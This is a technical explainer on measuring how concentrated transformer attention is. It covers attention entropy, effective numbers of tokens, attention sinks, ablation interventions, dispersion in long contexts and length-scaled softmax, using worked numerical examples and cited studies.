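# Effective attention and attention entropy: measuring how concentrated a transformer's attention is

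## How an attention head combines tokens

Attention entropy and effective attention are both calculated from the attention weights of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes information between them through attention heads. When a head updates a token, it gives a weight to every token it can draw on. These weights are non-negative and sum to one. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights. Effective attention is the weights minus the part that cancels out when the head computes its output.

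Since about the time the transformer was introduced, people have often read a large attention weight as a sign that the token matters. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced the architecture in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret and showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence. We can judge this interpretation by working through the arithmetic of a single head.

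### From queries and keys to weights

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has several heads. From the current vector of token *i*, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The query belongs to the token that the head is updating, while the keys and value vectors belong to the tokens it draws on. A scaled dot product of query and key gives the logit,

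$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key (64 in the original model). Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large logits push the next step into a region where training gradients almost vanish. That next step is softmax, which turns the logits into attention weights:

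$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The weights share one denominator, so raising one token's logit lowers the weight of every other token. A weight of 0.10 therefore depends on the other tokens' logits as well as on the match between that query and that key.

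In a model that writes text from left to right, each token must not draw on later tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the later tokens' logits to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Text encoders such as BERT, which many of the studies on this subject use, have no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other.

The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights:

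$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

This sum is the head output. An output matrix $W_O$ converts it to the full length of a token's vector, and the layer adds the result to the token's existing vector. The original formulation concatenates the outputs of all the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this equals running the heads separately and adding their results. They also stressed that where a head draws from, which is determined by queries and keys, is separable from what it carries over, which is determined by value vectors and the output matrix. Since multiplication by $W_O$ is linear, it can also be applied to each value vector before summing. This leaves the weights unchanged, although the matrix may stretch some value vectors and shrink others.

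### A head with four tokens

In this example, an attention head updates C, the last token in the sequence S, A, B, C, so the causal mask hides none of the four tokens. The head's value vectors have two components, and the output matrix leaves them unchanged.

| Token | Logit | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.64 | 0.70 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A | 0.69 | 0.10 | (2, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
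| B | 1.10 | 0.15 | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0) |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) |

The exponentials of the logits are 14, 2, 3 and 1. They sum to 20, so dividing each by 20 gives the weights. Adding up the last column gives the head output, (0.35, 0.05).

S acts as an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention while its value vector adds little to the head output. Sinks are usually the first token in the text or a delimiter. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and attributed sinks to softmax, whose weights must sum to one even when no token matches the query well.

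### Spread, contribution and dependence

"How concentrated is this head's attention, and on what?" runs together three questions that the example pulls apart.

One question is how spread out the weights are. Measures of this, such as attention entropy, use only the weights themselves. Here the weights are 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so the head is fairly concentrated by this standard. If S and A swapped value vectors, the entropy would stay the same, although the head's output would be quite different.

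Another question is how much each token adds to the head output. This depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, so the tokens rank differently than they do by weight alone. S has the largest weight but adds nothing. B has a larger weight than A but adds less, because A's value vector is twice as long. Effective attention addresses this question by discarding patterns of weight that don't change the output. Measures based on the size and direction of the value vectors also address it.

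A head's output alone is not enough to determine what the model's prediction depends on. Other heads in the layer add their own vectors, a feed-forward network then transforms the sum, and later layers may or may not use the result. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may give a token no weight because another head already uses it for the same purpose. A head may also add a large vector that a later component removes. Finding out what a prediction depends on requires changing something in the model and observing whether the prediction changes.

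### What a position holds in a deep layer

The labels A, B and C are strictly accurate only in the first layer, where A's value vector comes from A's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and its position. By later layers, heads have added vectors from other positions to A's, so a weight on position A in layer 10 is a weight on a mixture of information from A and other tokens.

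In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much the 12-layer version of BERT mixes information from different tokens. For every position and layer, they computed the gradient of the position's vector with respect to each input token, then converted the lengths of these gradients into shares that sum to one. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Although most of a deep position's sensitivity is to other tokens, its own token can usually still be identified from its vector. Using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest input token in the same sentence, Brunner and colleagues recovered the right token for 93% of the last layer's positions.

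These percentages are shares of sensitivity, and other ways of counting give a different picture. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares lengths of vectors within one layer's attention block. It splits the updated vector into a part that comes from the other tokens and a part that comes from the token itself, whether through the weight the token gives itself or through the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. The mixing ratio is then

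$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}.$$

Earlier work had assumed a value near 0.5. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports that the length-based analysis found that the residual connection and the normalisation step largely cancel the mixing. That is hard to reconcile with a token keeping under a third of the sensitivity after a single layer. Part of the gap must come from what each method counts. The ratio stops before the feed-forward network, while the gradients run through it but do not account for the input vector's size.

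The feed-forward networks also add information that isn't in the text. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) projected the vector at the last token of a subject's name onto the model's vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the results at layer 40 of the 48-layer GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They traced most of this added information to the early feed-forward networks. A late-layer head that puts a large weight on that position therefore draws on stored associations as well as the two words themselves.

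It is less clear how much of the mixture a value vector needs. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes a 12-layer model whose value vectors could also draw on a context-free source, computed either from the original embedding or in the first attention layer. Learned coefficients set the balance, and in several layers the coefficient of the ordinary, contextual component moved towards zero. The result concerns how much context value vectors need when they have an alternative. Ordinary transformers lack that alternative, so it doesn't imply that the mixture in existing models is any weaker.

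### Two ways to take a token away

Token importance, in the sense of dependence, is how much an output changes when we alter a token's input, key or value. The size of the change, and even the ranking of the tokens, depends on which one we alter. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, call the two common interventions the value path and the score path.

On the value path, one sets the token's value vector to zero and leaves the weights alone. The head output changes by

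$$\Delta o_i = -a_{ij} v_j.$$

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* applies this intervention, called value zeroing, to all the heads of a layer at once, then measures how much the direction of the layer's final output changes. The paper argues against deleting the token from the layer's input because that would also change the queries and keys. The attention weights would then shift, and the comparison would no longer be with the original attention pattern.

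On the score path, one removes the token's key from the competition, in practice by setting its logit to minus infinity as the causal mask does. Softmax then shares out the token's weight among the others in proportion to what they already have. A little algebra gives

$$\Delta o_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ij}} (o_i - v_j).$$

So zeroing doesn't change the head output when the value vector is zero, and removing the key doesn't change it when the value vector equals the head output. The results for the four tokens are below, with each change given as the length of a vector.

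| Token | Output with value zeroed | Change | Output with key removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | (0.35, 0.05) | 0 | (1.17, 0.17) | 0.82 |
| A | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.20 | (0.17, 0.06) | 0.18 |
| B | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.15 | (0.24, 0.06) | 0.12 |
| C | (0.35, 0) | 0.05 | (0.37, 0) | 0.05 |

S ranks last under one intervention and first, by a wide margin, under the other. Both results are correct because S supplies no content but holds 70% of the attention weight. Removing it multiplies the contributions of A, B and C by 3.3.

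The same difference appears in trained models. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tried both interventions on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and measured how much the patches' final-layer vectors changed. For sinks with near-zero value vectors, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink's value from another image had little effect. Removing the attention to these sinks changed the patches' vectors substantially more.

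Language models can fail completely when they lose the keys and values of a text's opening tokens. Xiao and colleagues limited Llama-2-13B to the keys and values of the most recent 1,024 tokens, so it lost the opening ones once a text exceeded that length. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, reached 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60. The model therefore needed some tokens at the start, but their content hardly mattered.

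Deleting a token from the input is an even blunter intervention, and its effect depends on how the model was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the start marker raised validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a model trained with the marker always in first position. A model trained without a start marker also reached a loss of 2.69.

An effect on a head's output may not carry through to the model's final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two interventions on the start token in models that control robots. Removing the key disturbed the head outputs more, on average, than zeroing the value did, but it disturbed the final action less from all 15 starting states. The average for head outputs excludes cases where the start token held nearly all the weight, because the factor $1/(1 - a_{ij})$ then becomes unstable. These were under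 3% of cases overall but about half of those in layer 1, where the start token receives the most attention, so the comparison of head outputs is weakest in that layer.

The effect of removing keys also depends on the layer. Geva and colleagues removed keys for the last token only, in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completes with "Apple". Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, but the effect peaked in earlier layers. By the upper layers, the relevant information from those words had already reached the last position, so a small effect in a late layer is weak evidence that a word was irrelevant.

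Value zeroing has a similar ambiguity. It keeps the weights fixed in the layer being tested, but later layers receive altered vectors and compute new weights from them. Elhage and colleagues describe how to avoid this by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. Freezing the patterns can change a token's measured importance, because the token can no longer influence where later heads attend.

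## Measuring spread with entropy

The question of spread is the easiest of the three to answer because it requires only the attention weights and no change to the model. But researchers measure spread in several ways, and two of these measures can rank the same pair of rows in opposite orders. A reported value also depends on how researchers average and normalise it.

### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

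Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of one row of attention weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum. The entropy is zero when one token has all the weight. It reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when every token has a weight of $1/n$. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give the entropy in bits and make the number 1.44 times as large.

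In the four-token example, the weights of S, A, B and C were 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. Their terms in the sum are 0.25, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.15, so the entropy is 0.91 nats. B's term is larger than S's, although B has less than a quarter of S's weight. The function $-a \ln a$ peaks at a weight of about 0.37 and falls on either side, so very large and very small weights both add little entropy.

A figure in nats is hard to interpret by itself, so people often convert it. The effective number of tokens, $\exp(H)$, is 2.5 for this row, which means that the row has the same entropy as one in which two and a half tokens share the weight equally. Normalised entropy divides by the maximum,

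$$\tilde{H}_i = \frac{H_i}{\ln n},$$

and therefore always lies between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.91/1.39, or 0.66. The two conversions are related by $\exp(H) = n^{\tilde{H}}$. A normalised entropy of 0.5 thus stands for 2 effective tokens out of 4, but for 32 out of 1,000 and 316 out of 100,000.

### Other measures of spread

The participation ratio is one over the sum of the squared weights:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}.$$

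If we draw two tokens independently, with probabilities given by the weights, the sum of squares is the probability of drawing the same token twice. With $n$ equal weights that probability is $1/n$, so the participation ratio, its reciprocal, is $n$. The example row has a sum of squares of 0.525 and a participation ratio of 1.9. The simplest measure is the largest weight, here 0.70. Its reciprocal, 1.4, is also a kind of effective number.

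All of these belong to one family of formulas:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Setting $q = 2$ gives the participation ratio. $N_q$ approaches $\exp(H)$ as $q$ approaches 1, and the reciprocal of the largest weight as $q$ goes to infinity. $N_q$ never increases as $q$ increases, so for any row $\exp(H)$ is at least the participation ratio, which is at least the reciprocal of the largest weight. Tokens with small weights affect the result less as $q$ increases.

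Another way to limit the effect of small weights is to discard them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines top-$k$ entropy as the entropy of the $k$ largest weights after rescaling them to sum to one. For the example row, top-2 entropy is 0.47 nats and top-3 entropy is 0.75 nats. The paper also defines a fixed-position entropy, which uses only the first 256 positions a token can attend to, and counts how many positions are needed to reach 50%, 70% or 90% of the weight. In the example, S alone accounts for 70%, and reaching 90% takes S, B and A.

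### Where the measures disagree

The table compares four rows. In the second, two of the 1,000 tokens each have half the weight. In the last two, one token has a weight of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Row | exp(H) | Participation ratio | Largest weight | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 4 tokens | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Two halves, 1,000 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
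| 0.9 and the rest, 1,000 tokens | 2.8 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 and the rest, 100,000 tokens | 4.4 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The row with a weight of 0.9 on one of 1,000 tokens is more spread out than the row with two halves when measured by entropy, but much more concentrated when measured by participation ratio or largest weight. The results differ because of the other 999 tokens, which share the remaining 0.1. Each has a weight of about 0.0001, which is negligible once squared, but entropy multiplies each weight by the size of its logarithm, which is large for small weights.

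The measures diverge further when the text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000. The effective number of tokens rises from 2.8 to 4.4, the participation ratio stays at 1.23 and normalised entropy falls from 0.15 to 0.13. Depending on the measure, someone could therefore report that this head's attention was spreading out, staying the same or becoming more concentrated, although its weight on the main token never changed. The entropy for this pattern is $0.33 + 0.1 \ln(n-1)$, which grows without limit as the text gets longer, but slowly enough that dividing it by $\ln n$ gives a falling value.

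Top-$k$ entropy, like the participation ratio, indicates that attention is concentrated in the row where one of 1,000 tokens has weight 0.9. The row's top-10 entropy is only 0.01 nats, because the other nine retained tokens together hold less than a thousandth of the weight.

Whether the small weights matter depends on the value vectors. If the 999 value vectors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the tail adds almost nothing to the head output. If they share a component, the tail adds a tenth of that component. No function of the weights can distinguish these cases, so it is sensible to report $\exp(H)$ together with the largest weight or the participation ratio. A large gap between the two measures indicates a long tail.

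### How the logits determine entropy

Because softmax produces the weights, we can also write entropy in terms of logits. Let $Z = \sum_l \exp(s_l)$ be the denominator of softmax for one row. Then $\ln a_j = s_j - \ln Z$, and substituting this into the definition gives

$$H = -\sum_j a_j (s_j - \ln Z) = \ln Z - \sum_j a_j s_j.$$

Entropy equals the logarithm of the softmax denominator $Z$ minus the attention-weighted mean of the logits. In the example, $Z$ is 20, so $\ln Z$ is 3.00. The mean logit is 2.08, and the difference is 0.91, as before.

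Adding a constant to every logit leaves the entropy unchanged, but multiplying the logits changes it. Suppose we multiply every logit by a positive number $\beta$ before softmax. (Many papers speak of a temperature $\theta$ instead, which is $1/\beta$.) The entropy becomes $\ln Z(\beta) - \beta \langle s \rangle$, where $\langle s \rangle$ is the mean of the original logits under the new weights. The derivative of $\ln Z(\beta)$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\langle s \rangle$, and the derivative of $\langle s \rangle$ is the variance of the logits under the same weights. Two terms cancel and leave

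$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

A variance can't be negative, so scaling the logits up always lowers the entropy, unless all the logits are equal. Doubling the example's logits raises S's weight from 0.70 to 0.93 and lowers the effective number of tokens from 2.5 to 1.35. Halving them raises the effective number to 3.5. Neither change affects the ranking of the tokens by weight, so a head can become more concentrated during training just because its query and key vectors get longer. Training can go wrong when logits grow so large that entropy collapses.

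### Why attention spreads out in long texts

The number of tokens matters as much as the scale of the logits. Suppose one token's logit exceeds all the others by $\Delta$, and the others are equal. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

The token needs a lead of $\ln(9(n-1))$ to have a weight of 0.9. That is 3.3 for 4 tokens, 9.1 for 1,000 and 13.7 for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required lead.

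If a token's lead stays the same while the text grows, attention becomes less concentrated. A token that leads by 9.1 has 90% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 8% among 100,000, and the effective number of tokens rises from 2.8 to about 51,000. This happens because the softmax denominator includes 100 times as many tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. Their starting point is a head whose logits always lie within a fixed range. If $\delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible logit, every weight satisfies

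$$\frac{1}{n} e^{-\delta/\theta} \le a_j \le \frac{1}{n} e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

The upper limit comes from giving one token the largest logit and replacing every term in the denominator with the smallest possible value. Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ don't depend on $n$, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens grows. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. The upper limit also implies that the entropy $H$ is at least $\ln n - \delta/\theta$, so the effective number of tokens must eventually grow in proportion to text length.

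The proof that a transformer's logits lie within a fixed range assumes that the model's inputs come from a finite set, such as a vocabulary. The vectors for a finite vocabulary lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous functions, so they map one closed, bounded region to another. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't leave the region spanned by the vectors being averaged. By induction over the layers, queries and keys stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text, and so do the logits computed from their dot products. Therefore, no token's attention weight exceeds a given threshold, however small, once the text is long enough.

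The theorem covers heads that can attend to the whole text and whose logits are dot products of queries and keys. It doesn't cover heads limited to a fixed window of recent tokens, because their $n$ doesn't keep growing with the text. Some models reduce each logit by a penalty that increases with distance. Their logits don't stay within a fixed range as the text grows, so the bound doesn't apply to them either.

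Veličković and colleagues illustrated the result with a small model containing a single attention head, which they trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head concentrated its weight on the largest item. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, the weights drifted towards uniform. They also asked Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, for the maximum of increasingly long sequences, and plotted the entropy of the heads in its first block. The small model provides stronger evidence, because entropy rises with length even for a head that keeps 0.9 of its weight on one token. Higher entropy in a longer text therefore doesn't by itself show that a head has stopped concentrating on one token. The rate of increase is more informative. For each unit of $\ln n$, entropy rises by 0.1 nats for a head that keeps 0.9 of its weight on one token, and by about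 1 nat for a fully dispersing head.

How soon dispersion matters in practice depends on the logit spread $\delta$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured spreads between 2.28 and 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69. In the larger Gemma 7B, the range was 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82. By the bound above, a head with the 2B model's average spread can't put more than about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. A head with the 2B model's widest spread could still put 90% on one token among roughly 290,000, and a head with the 7B model's widest spread could do so among more than ten trillion. At the context lengths people use, the theorem is therefore a practical constraint on only some heads.

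Dispersion also isn't harmful in every head. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of inputs, no matter how many there are. The maximum is sharp because one input determines it. A head that computes an average, which depends on all the inputs, isn't harmed by spreading its weights.

Other forms of attention may also disperse. *SEMA* (2025), which proposes an attention design for images, extends the argument of *Softmax is not Enough* from softmax to other functions that turn scores into normalised weights. It concludes that attention will disperse for any suitable function that a neural network is likely to use. Differential attention subtracts one matrix of attention weights from another to cancel noise. This allows negative weights, so a token's weight is no longer limited to at least a fixed multiple of $1/n$, but the conclusion still applies.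 *SEMA* also cites evidence that linear attention, an alternative that needs less compute than softmax, disperses much faster.

### Scaling the logits with length

If growing length raises entropy and scaling up the logits lowers it, an obvious remedy is to scale the logits by something that grows with length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, multiplied them by $\log n$:

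$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j \log n)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l \log n)}.$$

When one token's score is exactly 1 higher than each of the others, its weight under ordinary softmax is $e/(e + n - 1)$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ replaces $e$ with $e^{\log n} = n$, so the weight becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which stays above one half at every length. Chiang and Cholak used this to construct transformers that decide whether a string of symbols begins with a 1, with as little prediction error as desired. They also tested the change on machine translation. It made no significant difference to translation quality when training and test sentences had the same distribution of lengths, but it helped significantly when the training sentences had up to 20 tokens and the test sentences were longer.

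Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at nearly the same formula by experiment. He trained a model with 162 million parameters in which the factor on the logits could take any value at each length from 1 to 1,024. The model learned one number per length, shared by all heads, along with a scale and an offset for each head. After training, the learned numbers closely followed a logarithmic curve. This is useful evidence because nothing in the set-up favoured a logarithm. On the basis of this result, Nakanishi defined Scalable-Softmax as

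$$a_j = \frac{n^{s z_j}}{\sum_l n^{s z_l}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit and $s$ is a number that each head learns. It is the same as multiplying the logits by $s \ln n$ before ordinary softmax. In his 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, it added 144 parameters.

With this change, the lead a token needs to hold a given weight no longer grows with length. For a weight of 0.9 against equal competitors, the required lead is $1.32/s$ at 1,000 tokens and $1.19/s$ at 100,000, whereas under ordinary softmax it rises from 9.1 to 13.7. If the top token leads the second by $\Delta$, the other tokens' combined weight relative to the top one is at most about $n^{1 - s\Delta}$. When $\Delta$ is greater than $1/s$, this bound shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so the top token's weight approaches 1 and attention becomes more concentrated. When all the logits lie within $1/s$ of one another,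 the largest weight approaches zero and attention becomes more diffuse.

Nakanishi pretrained each version on about 419 billion tokens. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by roughly 0.008, and removing the learned $s$ made little difference. The gains were larger on longer texts. After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the models with Scalable-Softmax kept a low test loss up to about ten times that length, while the standard model's loss rose noticeably. Adding a learned offset to the factor gave the lowest training loss but weakened performance on long texts, which fits the theory, because the offset doesn't grow with $n$.

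The models use rotary position encoding, which builds position into queries and keys. To run them on long texts, Nakanishi multiplied a constant in this encoding by 50 and did not train them further. The change made the standard model perform worse even on short texts. Part of Scalable-Softmax's advantage may therefore come from tolerating the changed encoding rather than from preventing dispersion.

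Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in training also worked less well than using it throughout. A model that switched after pretraining struggled on shorter texts, though one that switched for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps came fairly close to the model trained with it from the start. Heads evidently adapt the size of their logits to the formula they train with.

Later work mostly supports the remedy, with qualifications. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), a paper on position encoding, tested whether models with and without Scalable-Softmax could find a passkey in a text longer than those they were trained on. Scalable-Softmax helped with almost every position encoding, but the choice of encoding mattered with or without it. The paper concludes that a good position encoding is necessary for handling longer texts but not sufficient.

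*TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a transformer for tabular data, cites 2025 theoretical work by Chen and colleagues that found that scaling by $\log n$ is necessary to keep attention sharp. The bound in the previous section suggests why. If we multiply logits with a spread of $\delta$ by $\beta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\beta\delta}/n$. $\beta$ has to grow at least as fast as $\ln n / \delta$ to keep this limit from falling to zero as $n$ grows.

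*TabICLv2* also discusses alternatives. One is to replace softmax, but the replacements need special implementations that don't work with the fast attention software built around softmax. Another is Selective Attention (2024), which uses small networks to set a separate temperature for each query, regardless of length. By the argument just given, a temperature that stays above some fixed positive value can only delay dispersion, though the delay may be long enough for a particular application.

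Veličković and colleagues proposed adjusting the temperature when the model runs, which they called an ad hoc technique. They also explained why one can't set the temperature to zero and give all the weight to the top token. A head needs large parameters in its query and key matrices to be sharp, and these encourage overfitting, so the wrong item is more likely to have the largest logit in bigger sets. Sharpening the attention weights then lowers accuracy. All the remedies share this limit, because scaling the logits never changes which token has the largest one.

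All of these methods make it harder to compare models by entropy. A head with logits scaled by $\ln n$ and a head with ordinary softmax can have the same entropy at one sequence length and very different entropies at another. A comparison should therefore use the weights computed after any scaling and cover more than one length.

### Averaging before or after taking entropy

Researchers rarely report the entropy of a single row. They average over tokens, texts and often heads, and the order of the steps matters. One can calculate the entropy of each row and average the results, or average the rows and calculate one entropy. Entropy is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

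$$H(\text{average row}) \ge \text{average of } H(\text{row}).$$

Two heads attend to the same four tokens, one with the example's weights of 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and the other with those weights in reverse order. Each has an entropy of 0.91 nats and an effective number of tokens of 2.5. The average of the two rows is 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375, which has an entropy of 1.26 nats and an effective number of 3.5. Normalised entropy rises from 0.66 to 0.91, although neither head is that diffuse. In general, averaging $m$ rows before computing entropy, instead of averaging their entropies, can add up to $\ln m$ nats. It adds the full $\ln m$ when no two rows put weight on the same token.

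In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of heads in another transformer for tables, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy for each sample and query, then average the results. They call the reverse order incorrect because it systematically overestimates entropy. They are right if the aim is to describe a typical row, but averaging the rows first measures how widely they range when taken together. The difference between the two figures measures how much the rows differ from one another, and it is zero only when all the rows are the same.

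A comparison of vision transformers shows how much the choice of calculation can matter. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) added two training losses to DINOv2, a method for training image models without labels. The losses encourage heads to focus on particular regions of an image. They then calculated normalised entropy both ways, averaging over the ImageNet validation images.

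| Training | Entropy per head, then averaged | Entropy of the head-averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2 with the focusing losses | 0.749 | 0.917 |

When entropy was calculated per head, the new losses made attention much more concentrated. The effective number of patches per head fell from about 106 to about 52, if the maximum corresponds to the 196 patches in each image. When the heads were averaged before entropy was calculated, the effective number barely changed, because the heads focused on different places and together still covered most of the image.

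Li and colleagues average the attention weights over all the heads of one layer before taking entropy, since they want one figure per token. A high value can therefore mean either that every head spreads its weights widely or that each head focuses narrowly on a different position. Their figures aren't comparable with those of Gupta and colleagues, even though both papers report a normalised attention entropy.

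Exponentiating the average entropy of several attention rows gives the geometric mean of their effective numbers of tokens. If one row has an effective number of 1 and another has 100, the geometric mean is 10 and the ordinary mean is 50.5. Either is defensible, but a paper should state which one it reports.

### Visible tokens and length

In a model with a causal mask, a row's maximum entropy depends on the token's position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always zero. The tenth can have an entropy of up to $\ln 10$, and the thousandth up to $\ln 1000$. An unnormalised average over a text therefore mixes rows with very different maximums, and later tokens tend to look more diffuse simply because they can attend to more tokens.

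Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens visible in that row corrects this, and is what Li and colleagues do. The first row has to be left out because its maximum entropy is zero. Dividing by the logarithm of the full text length instead gives scores that are too low, especially for short texts. For example, a causal head that gives equal weight to every visible token has the most diffuse attention possible and should score 1. If we average its entropy over all rows and divide by the logarithm of the full length, it scores only 0.86 on a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.66 on a text of 10.

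Some comparisons require normalisation. Gupta and colleagues compare two datasets that give their model 4 and 35 tokens, so the maximum entropy is about 2.6 times as large for the second. But the same normalised entropy can still correspond to different effective numbers of tokens. They report a normalised entropy of 0.22 for one head on both datasets, which corresponds to roughly 1.4 effective tokens out of 4 and 2.2 out of 35.

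Normalised entropy can even move in the wrong direction when the text length changes. If a head always divides its weight equally among 10 tokens, its normalised entropy is 0.33 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.20 in a text of 100,000. If it always divides its weight equally among a tenth of the tokens, normalised entropy rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Neither change reflects a different pattern of attention, since the first head's effective number stays constant, as does the second head's effective share of the text. Normalised entropy stays constant only when the effective number grows as a fixed power of the length, which is seldom what people want to test. For comparisons across lengths, it is safer to report the unnormalised effective number along with $n$.

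Leaving out a token also changes the entropy. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, exclude the classification token, an extra token that does not correspond to any part of the image, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one before computing entropy. This suits their study of how patches attend to other patches, but the result describes only the weight that went to patches. A head that gives 99% of its weight to the classification token and spreads the last 1% evenly would appear completely diffuse. The same step matters for attention sinks. Excluding S from the example row and rescaling the other weights gives a normalised entropy of 0.92.

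### What entropy leaves out

Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the weights, so it can't identify the token with the most weight. If S and C exchanged weights in the example, the entropy would still be 0.91, but the head would now concentrate on C. Two heads with low entropy may focus on different tokens, and one head may have the same entropy in two texts while doing different things in each.

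For the same reason, entropy contains no information about distance. Santiago Toledo and Martínez pair it with mean attention distance, which averages the distance between a patch and the patches it draws on:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}\, d(i,j),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between two patches as a fraction of the image grid's diagonal. A head that always focuses on the opposite corner and a head that always focuses on the next patch both have zero entropy, but their mean distances are very different. Conversely, a head with a short mean distance may focus on one neighbour or spread its weight over many.

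In small vision transformers trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, a training method that altered the images more heavily lowered the smallest mean distance of any head from 0.316 to 0.008. On the models' grid of 8 by 8 patches, the nearest neighbour is 0.10 away, so a mean distance of 0.008 implies that the head gives more than 90% of its weight to the patch it is updating. The head is local, but neither that word nor a low entropy would reveal that it gives almost no weight to neighbouring patches.

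In language models too, attention can be concentrated without being on nearby tokens. Li and colleagues compared the lowest-entropy fifth of tokens in each response with the highest-entropy fifth. For the low-entropy tokens, a given share of the attention weight was concentrated in fewer positions, whichever definition of entropy they used. The results for distance were less stable. Under normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended to slightly more distant positions if anything, because their attention was focused on a few relevant places in a long text.

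Attention entropy is also different from the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Across 97,995 tokens, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between the two. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" were often hard to predict despite concentrated attention, while some predictable words, such as "divide" and "minus", had diffuse attention.

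Entropy also can't show how much the most heavily weighted token adds to the head's output, because the formula doesn't include the value vectors. Low entropy doesn't show that the model needs the head, either. Gupta and colleagues found two heads in the same layer with nearly equal entropy, but only one of them made much difference to the prediction when they disabled it.

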